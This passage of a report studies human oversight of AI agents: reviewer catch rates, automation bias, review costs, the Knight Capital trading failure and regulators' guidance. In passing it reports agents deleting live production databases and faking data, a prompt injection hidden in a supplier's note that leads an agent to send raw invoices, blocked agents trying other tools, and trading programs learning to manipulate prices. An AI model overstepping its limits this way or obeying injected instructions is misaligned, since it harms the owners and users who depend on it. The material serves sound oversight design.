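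The cases that become public are also unusual. Lemkin and Crane posted about theirs while they were still angry, whereas a large company may prefer to repair the damage quietly. Public records can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, lists "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

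For the same reason, the incidents don't show whether agents delete live data more often than people do. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, but it has published no rates for either. Railway customers can now cancel a deletion within 48 hours, so if Railway can tell agents' requests from people's, it could report how often customers cancel each kind.

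## How well reviewers catch errors, and what review costs

In three experiments from 2026, people supervising AI agents let through between 24% and 61% of the bad actions or faulty code they saw. Each person judged only a few cases, and bad cases were common. A reviewer at work may see only one bad action in a thousand, and people miss more errors when errors are rare. Review is also expensive. If each important action gets one minute of review, a company with 100 busy agents could need about 59 reviewers on duty.

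### When the AI is wrong

According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias comes from breast screening. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

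When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, 25% among moderately experienced radiologists and 46% among very experienced radiologists.

The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in 30% of the later cases, so the study doesn't show how often a real product would mislead anyone. It also compares readings made with correct suggestions to readings made with wrong ones, not to unaided readings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers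 did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. There were only three readers at each experience level, so this is weak evidence that experts aren't misled by wrong AI marks.

An approval request is similar to these suggestions because the reviewer sees the agent's answer before forming her own. For example, a clerk who reads "Refund $600" starts from $600 when she considers how much to refund.

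### When a person improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). In over 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as at an approval gate.

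The average hides a large difference. Where people did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Two tasks from one of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

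Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. Combinations of humans and AI also did better at creating content, such as text or images, than at choosing between fixed options, which is what a reviewer does when approving or rejecting an agent's action. The gain in creative tasks (*g* = 0.19) could be due to chance, but the difference between that gain and the loss in decision tasks (*g* = −0.27) probably isn't.

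*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) updates the earlier findings to cover generative AI, the kind that agents run on. The researchers used AI agents to find and code 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but again did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers caution that this is only a correlation.

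These averages don't show whether a company should keep its reviewers, because most measures of accuracy count every mistake equally. A clerk who wrongly rejects ten good refunds but stops one $50,000 transfer to a fraudster has lowered the system's accuracy and saved the company a lot of money. The averages do suggest that reviewers add most when they know something the agent doesn't, for example that the owner has ordered a code freeze.

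### Rare errors

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In their artificial baggage-screening task, observers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% of them did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

People miss an even larger share of targets when those targets appear less than 1% of the time. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analysed millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Training doesn't remove the effect, which studies cited in *Comparing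 Breast Screening Protocols* also found in radiologists and airport security officers.

One cause is that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything. Another is habit, since someone who has pressed "nothing here" hundreds of times may press it again before she has finished looking. An "approve" button could easily produce the same habit. However, these experiments involve finding an object in a cluttered picture, and the effect may be smaller for a refund request, which is a few lines of text.

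### People supervising agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed how people check a coding agent's finished work. They had 36 people with at least basic Python skills complete six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed an automatic check in two, and was wrong but passed the check in two (a "silent defect"). The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

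In one silent defect, code that was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check. But in 23 cases they did only something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code, and in another five they produced evidence of the defect without recognising it. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a manager would learn little by asking reviewers whether they are sure.

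The other two experiments tested approval of actions before they happen. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both allowed, so the request looks fine by itself. Volunteers who saw an ordinary approval prompt approved 55% of the requests that broke the instructions.

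In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested 113 people without professional software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The published figures imply that people asked to approve or reject each action let through about 40% of the overreaching actions, and that an automated reviewer let through about 46%.

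A third group in Yan's experiment first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. This group let through about 60% of the excessive actions. Its members had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead themselves, though some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, because users can welcome actions they didn't ask for. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time once setup was counted.

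These experiments support the earlier findings that people often accept a machine's bad work, even when their only job is to check it, and that expertise helps. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

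None of the three experiments tested rare errors. At least a third of the cases in each were bad, so catch rates at work could be much lower. But the participants had little to lose, and one told Dissanayake's team that the tasks "felt low stakes", so someone protecting their own company's database may try harder. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes the wider criticism that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and says that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real settings.

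### Green's case against relying on overseers

Ben Green examined 41 policies on government algorithms. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that a person keeps discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Drawing on the research available by 2021, he argues that all three approaches fail.

An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Reviewers with real discretion can do more than approve, but they often use that discretion badly. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which led to more detention. London police overseeing a facial recognition system judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Policies that call for meaningful input rely on reviewers to understand the algorithm and think independently,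 but Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more, and others in which automation bias persisted after training.

Green attributes these failures to agencies buying an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then asking the same staff to find its mistakes. The hotel review results fit this account well.

His other argument is that an agency can adopt a flawed system and then blame the overseer. He illustrates it with a case in Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said the facial recognition had not failed. By the chief's own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time.

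Green's argument about ability applies to some agents better than others. He was writing mostly about predictions the overseer can't check by looking up the answer, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Even so, he cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A clerk, by contrast, can look up the price of a kettle, and Jason Lemkin could have refused a database command during a code freeze without understanding what the command did. But a programmer who accepts code too long or difficult for her to follow is in much the same position as the overseers Green describes.

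Green's argument about blame is harder to answer because it would hold even if reviewers were fairly good at catching errors. He doesn't propose removing reviewers. He wants agencies to show by experiment that people can oversee a system before adopting it, and then to get public approval. A company could test oversight of its own agents this way at modest cost.

### Evidence for the remedies

Defenders of human oversight can reply that reviewers would catch more errors with training, better displays, a chance to judge before they see the AI's answer, and planted test errors. Some evidence supports each of these measures, though it comes mostly from small experiments.

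Training seems to work best when people learn about their own mistakes. After three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants which of their solutions had failed. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They recognised more of the defects but didn't check more often, and practice may explain part of the gain. The effect of a warning alone may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, though the second figure is based on just six people.

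Better displays have more direct support. Hossain and colleagues gave each of four groups a different one:

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
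| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from showing reviewers more information. The difference between the two fullest displays could be due to chance, and reviewers did equally badly with both on violations that depended on several linked steps. Reviewers took twice as long with the best display as with the plainest, and refused slightly more good requests.

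*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways to show people an agent's steps. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, one design helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence. The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people improved more with AI that explained itself, but Green cites studies in which explanations increased trust in wrong advice. Both could be true, because if an AI is usually right, trusting it more will raise a person's average score even as she accepts more of its mistakes.

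Having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's is promising but less well tested on agents. Green, though generally pessimistic, cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. The aneurysm readings are consistent with this, as inexperienced readers did better without the AI on the scans it got wrong. The refund clerk could read the complaint and enter an amount before the screen shows the agent's. If she enters $60 and the agent has proposed $600, the software can flag the difference even if she is tired. However, the shop would save less labour this way.

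Airports already use planted errors. Many countries require software that projects fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which students searched for rare letters on a screen, and the researchers added trials that contained a target and gave feedback. In one experiment with 32 students, detection of the real targets rose from 68% to 76%, without a significant increase in false alarms.

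The benefit was narrow, because students got no better at finding one letter when every planted target was the other. A shop that plants only inflated refunds may therefore train its clerks to notice nothing else. Planted errors may also be no better than a second reviewer, since adding them did not improve detection over double screening in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

Several simpler ideas have failed. Becker and colleagues list experiments in which filming observers, or showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, did not reduce the effect of rarity. Making people wait before answering did not eliminate it. Requiring reviewers to spend at least 30 seconds on each case would stop the fastest rubber-stamping, but this evidence suggests it wouldn't make them look more carefully.

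Planted errors measure the catch rate, so they are worth using even if they don't make reviewers more attentive. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 61% and 79%. The software has to block a planted action even when the reviewer approves it, or a missed error will cause real damage.

### Reviewing 3,000 actions an hour

Suppose a company runs 100 agents, each agent takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as payments or deletions, and each review takes 60 seconds. Any company can replace these assumed numbers with its own.

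The agents take 3,000 such actions an hour, so reviewing them all takes 50 hours of work every hour. If reviewers spend 85% of their paid time reviewing, the company needs about 59 on duty (50 ÷ 0.85). If the agents run day and night, it needs about 250 people on 40-hour weeks. One person could sign all 3,000 in an hour at the 1.2 seconds per case in Cigna's records.

Reviewing only the riskiest 2% means checking 60 actions an hour, which would take one person the full hour. That still requires two reviewers, because one who takes breaks would fall steadily behind.

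Now suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is harmful and reviewers catch 70% of the harmful actions they see. The agents then take three harmful actions an hour. Under full review, reviewers stop 2.1 of them and miss 0.9 an hour, or about 22 a day.

Whether this is worth the money depends on the size of the loss. Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *d* the share of harmful actions that reviewers catch, *L* the loss from a harmful action, and *c* the cost of a review, including delay. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when

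*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

At $1 a review, the break-even loss is 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.7), or about $1,430. Reviewing every $60 refund would therefore cost more than it saves, even though some refunds are wrong. Full review would be worthwhile for $8,000 supplier payments if the company couldn't recover the money. *L* includes only the loss that remains after repairs, so a 48-hour delay on deletions can reduce the need for review more than a better reviewer can.

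Review costs more than the $1 in wages. If each wait costs the company another $2, for example because a customer gives up, the break-even loss rises to about $4,290. Wrongly refusing actions also costs money. Volunteers using the best display in Hossain and colleagues' experiment refused 14% of the good requests. If reviewers did the same here and each mistaken refusal cost $5 to sort out, the break-even loss would be about $2,440, excluding the cost of delays.

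The same rule can help a company choose a display. Compared with the plainest display, the best one raised the catch rate from 45% to 76% but added about 17 seconds to a review, which costs $0.28 at $1 a minute. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, the extra time is worth its cost when a harmful action would cause a loss above about $910. This assumes reviewers would catch rare errors at the same rates, which is doubtful.

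### If attention falls, or risky actions look ordinary

The 70% catch rate is the weakest assumption. Harmful actions that occur once in 1,000 are about as rare as the items that Airport Scanner players found only 27% of the time. With a 27% catch rate, full review would still require paying 59 reviewers, but it would let through 2.2 harmful actions an hour instead of 0.9, and the break-even loss would be about $3,700.

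Having many changes to review could also make reviewers less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) compared earlier and later reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose from 30% to 37%, while the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11% to 6%. This may be approval fatigue, but the agents may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which code to trust. Like the approval rates for Claude Code's prompts, these figures don't show how many bad changes got through.

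*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how reviewer fatigue would affect the choice of which actions to review. If every request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, sending more requests eventually makes the system less safe, because the reviewer approves the dangerous one along with the rest. In the model, the system is safest when reviewers check only some of the actions.

Reviewing fewer actions works only if the company can tell which ones are risky. The table varies how well the company sorts its actions by risk and how many harmful ones reviewers catch, and keeps the other assumptions the same.

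| Actions reviewed | Harmful actions that reach a reviewer | Share of those caught | Harmful actions that pass each hour | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70% | 0.90 | $1,430 |
| All, with poor attention | 100% | 27% | 2.19 | $3,700 |
| Riskiest 2%, good sorting | 89% | 70% | 1.13 | $32 |
| Riskiest 2%, mediocre sorting | 50% | 70% | 1.95 | $57 |
| 2% chosen at random | 2% | 70% | 2.96 | $1,430 |

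The 89% is the share of violations that Hossain and colleagues' software monitor detected in 120 test cases. With sorting that good, two reviewers would stop nearly as many harmful actions as 59 would. Reviewing the other 2,940 actions as well would catch one more harmful action about every four hours, at roughly $12,700 per additional action caught. A company that moves millions of dollars might still pay that. If reviewing everything reduced the catch rate to 27%, selective review would let through less harm as long as the sorting found at least 39% of the harmful actions.

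Good sorting also makes the reviewers' job easier. About 1 in 22 of the actions they see would be harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000, so rarity should be less of a problem. Planting errors also becomes practical. To make a tenth of the queue bad under full review, the company would have to add about 330 test cases an hour, which is more than five hours of work. Under selective review, it would have to add only about four test cases an hour.

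The sorting must also raise few false alarms. To stay within 60 reviews an hour, it can flag no more than about 1.9% of the harmless actions. Claude Code's automated reviewer would meet that limit if it did as well here as in Anthropic's tests, where it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Software can also block outright any action it classifies as rule-breaking with high confidence. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor this way with one agent, the share of unsafe actions that went ahead fell from 43% to 5%, with a small loss of legitimate work.

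Harmful actions that look ordinary are the hardest to sort. The file for the auditor would pass any rule based on the recipient, and a large claim split into small payments would pass a limit on their size. A company could test how well it catches harmful actions by feeding 100 known bad ones of different kinds into the system before the sorting step, then counting how many reach a reviewer and how many she refuses. It would learn much faster this way than by reviewing a random 1% of the actions it normally lets through. With good sorting, that random review would find a harmful action about once every 430 hours, or 18 days, of continuous running.

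## Automated trading, where machines outran human approval

Brokers' computers send orders to stock exchanges far faster than anyone could approve them. US rules therefore require brokers to use software that blocks bad orders before they leave the firm, and the rules make people responsible for setting and checking the software's limits. Knight Capital, a large US broker, lacked some of these limits on 1 August 2012. A faulty software release led it to make about 4 million unwanted trades in 45 minutes, and it lost over $460 million.

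The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. It agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule on automatic limits.

### The server that one technician missed

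Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, counted the shares traded and stopped once it had filled the customer's order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop once an order was filled.

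In July 2012 Knight was preparing new code for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. To switch it on, Knight's programmers reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if every server had the new code. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

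At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders for shares that Knight's customers had already received. The router traded 397 million shares in 154 companies while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%.

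### Why the people present could not stop it in time

When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the system couldn't match to a customer's order. That mix made it hard to tell where the new positions came from.

Their main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades were made. It raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Above all, it had no connection to the router and couldn't stop an order.

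Knight's technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated Power Peg on those servers too, though undoing the latest change is a sensible first step when software fails.

This was human-on-the-loop oversight without a rule for when to intervene. The SEC concluded that technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Without that guidance, a technician might well have hesitated to switch off a router that handled about 1% of US share trading.

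People could not realistically have approved each trade, because the router made about 1,500 a second. Even at the 1.2 seconds per case in Cigna's records, approving them all in 45 minutes would have taken nearly 1,800 people. The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so most would have looked ordinary to a reviewer who saw them one at a time.

### Limits checked before an order leaves the firm

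The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of failure. Under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced, a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance;
- orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, either singly or over a short period;
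- orders that appear to be duplicates.

Brokers had to start complying with the rule in July 2011, a year before Knight's failure. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The table compares what Knight had with what a working control might have done.

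| Control | At Knight | Likely effect if it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the price or size of one order | A price limit that didn't cover these 212 orders | Small, since most of the trades were small |
| Check for duplicates | None on orders leaving the router | Would have caught the repeated orders early |
| Limit on total exposure | A $2 million limit on the account, which blocked nothing | Would have stopped the trading early |
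| Procedure for disconnecting a faulty system | None | Would have shortened the failure, depending on how fast staff acted |

Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, or about $2.5 million for each second of the failure. At a steady pace, they would have passed the $2 million limit in the first second. That limit may have been too low to enforce automatically, because the account also held other positions, but even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. Knight lost about 7 cents per dollar of its final position. At that rate, the loss on a $100 million position would have been around $7 million.

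The position of the checks matters as much as the amounts. Knight checked orders at several points before they reached its router, but the fault arose inside the router. The SEC faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before orders went to the market, such as one that compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. Knight knew how to build an automatic stop, since one of its trading groups had software that shut down certain strategies when they passed their limits.

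EU Regulation 2017/589 on algorithmic trading also requires firms to test their algorithms, monitor trading in real time and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Cancelling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, and Knight's router would have kept sending new orders until someone also disconnected it. The ability to cancel orders is therefore a backup to the automatic limits.

### What is left for people to do

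Under these rules, people make fewer decisions, but each one affects far more trades. They set the limits, approve new software, respond to alerts and take responsibility for the results. Knight had people in all four roles, and its failures show what each role requires.

Someone had set a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected it to software that could enforce it. The SEC found that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" of software releases could have averted the event. That check would have covered eight servers, and a reviewer could have finished it before the market opened. This is a good argument for requiring human approval before software starts acting.

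Alerts need a recipient who knows what to do with them. The 97 emails were accurate and gave Knight almost an hour and a half to act, but they went to people who had no duty to read them.

The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a weaker statement, that the company had "processes" to comply, and didn't notice the difference. Eight senior employees had signed statements with a similar mistake. Senior executives, too, can sign without checking what they are approving. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokers. Its *Market Access Rule* describes firms that periodically test their controls and base the certification on the results, which gives the chief executive something to check. FINRA also requires people who design or significantly modify trading algorithms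 to register.

People also have to learn from smaller failures. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### What carries over to AI agents

The refund shop could copy much of this. Its software could cap the agent's total refunds per hour, which would limit the damage from a thousand mistaken $60 refunds that each fall under the single-payment limit. It could also make the comparison that Knight's router lacked, by checking that the total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid. This check would stop a $400 refund for a $60 kettle, which the shop's $500 limit would allow.

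When the agent reaches the hourly cap, the software should cut off its access to the payment tool until a person restores it. Knight's staff tried to find the cause before they stopped the trading. An automatic cut-off lets the shop's staff look for the cause after the agent's payments have stopped.

The shop can also require a second person to check each new model, rewritten instruction or added tool, treating each as a software release. An agent may handle a case correctly in a test and differently a week later, so testing gives less assurance here than it would have at Knight, where a retest could have revealed Power Peg's consistent fault.

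The limits themselves are harder to transfer to AI agents. Every trade has a price and a size, so a broker can add up positions in 154 companies and cap the total in dollars. An agent that writes to customers, edits records and deletes files has no such total. The shop could cap the number of deletions, but PocketOS lost its live database in a single deletion. For actions like that, the shop has to rely on approval gates, narrow credentials and backups.

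A router also has a clear standard for correct behaviour, which is that it should never trade more shares than the customer ordered. An instruction such as "sort out this customer's complaint" sets no such exact standard. A firm can also usually offset a mistaken trade, at a cost. Knight could sell the shares it didn't want, but a company can't take back private data that its agent has emailed to a stranger.

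An agent blocked by a limit may try a different tool, whereas a faulty router doesn't look for another way to trade. An agent's limit therefore has to cover every tool that can pay out money.

### What financial regulators say about agents

FINRA has become stricter about agents within a year, though only in its advice. *GenAI*, a chapter of the annual report FINRA published in December 2025, lists agents that act "without human validation and approval" as a risk. It suggests that brokers consider where to have a human in the loop, but doesn't require them to have one anywhere. FINRA also noted that existing law applies whatever technology a broker uses, so a broker whose agent sent orders to an exchange would still need the limits in Rule 15c3-5.

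In the January 2026 post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, listed agents that execute trades among the types brokers were beginning to explore, with "varying levels of human oversight". He added that the post created no new requirements.

FINRA's next annual report, published in December 2026, goes further. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems that trade, make payments or change accounts, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A broker that followed this advice would not need anyone to approve an agent's trades, because the agent couldn't make any. The advice on shutdown authority addresses the gap the SEC found at Knight.

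Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) puts more weight on who is responsible. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator holds firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance even when another company supplied the AI. It expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". Knight's monitoring tool, which fell behind in heavy trading, would not have met that expectation for controls. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent.

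Few British firms yet give agents much freedom. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports on a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, in which 105 firms answered detailed questions about agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, 46% had systems that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers within the next year.

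Firms could give several answers, and the 22% counts those that use this kind of agent, not those that require approval for all their agents. With so few respondents, the figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. Still, predefined rules were about twice as common as approval, and trading rules reflect the same preference.

JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater don't let AI decide on trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The industry has long relied on automated trading, but a router like Knight's only carries out an order that someone has already placed. An AI system that decides on trades also chooses what to buy.

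Regulators also worry about what happens when many firms use agents at once. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England has warned that agents could amplify market swings, and has examined how agents at different firms might respond to similar information. 凤凰网 describes a simulation by researchers at the Wharton School in which trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices by reacting to one another, without communicating. Limits at each firm would not necessarily prevent either problem, since every firm could stay within its own limit while all of them sold at the same time.
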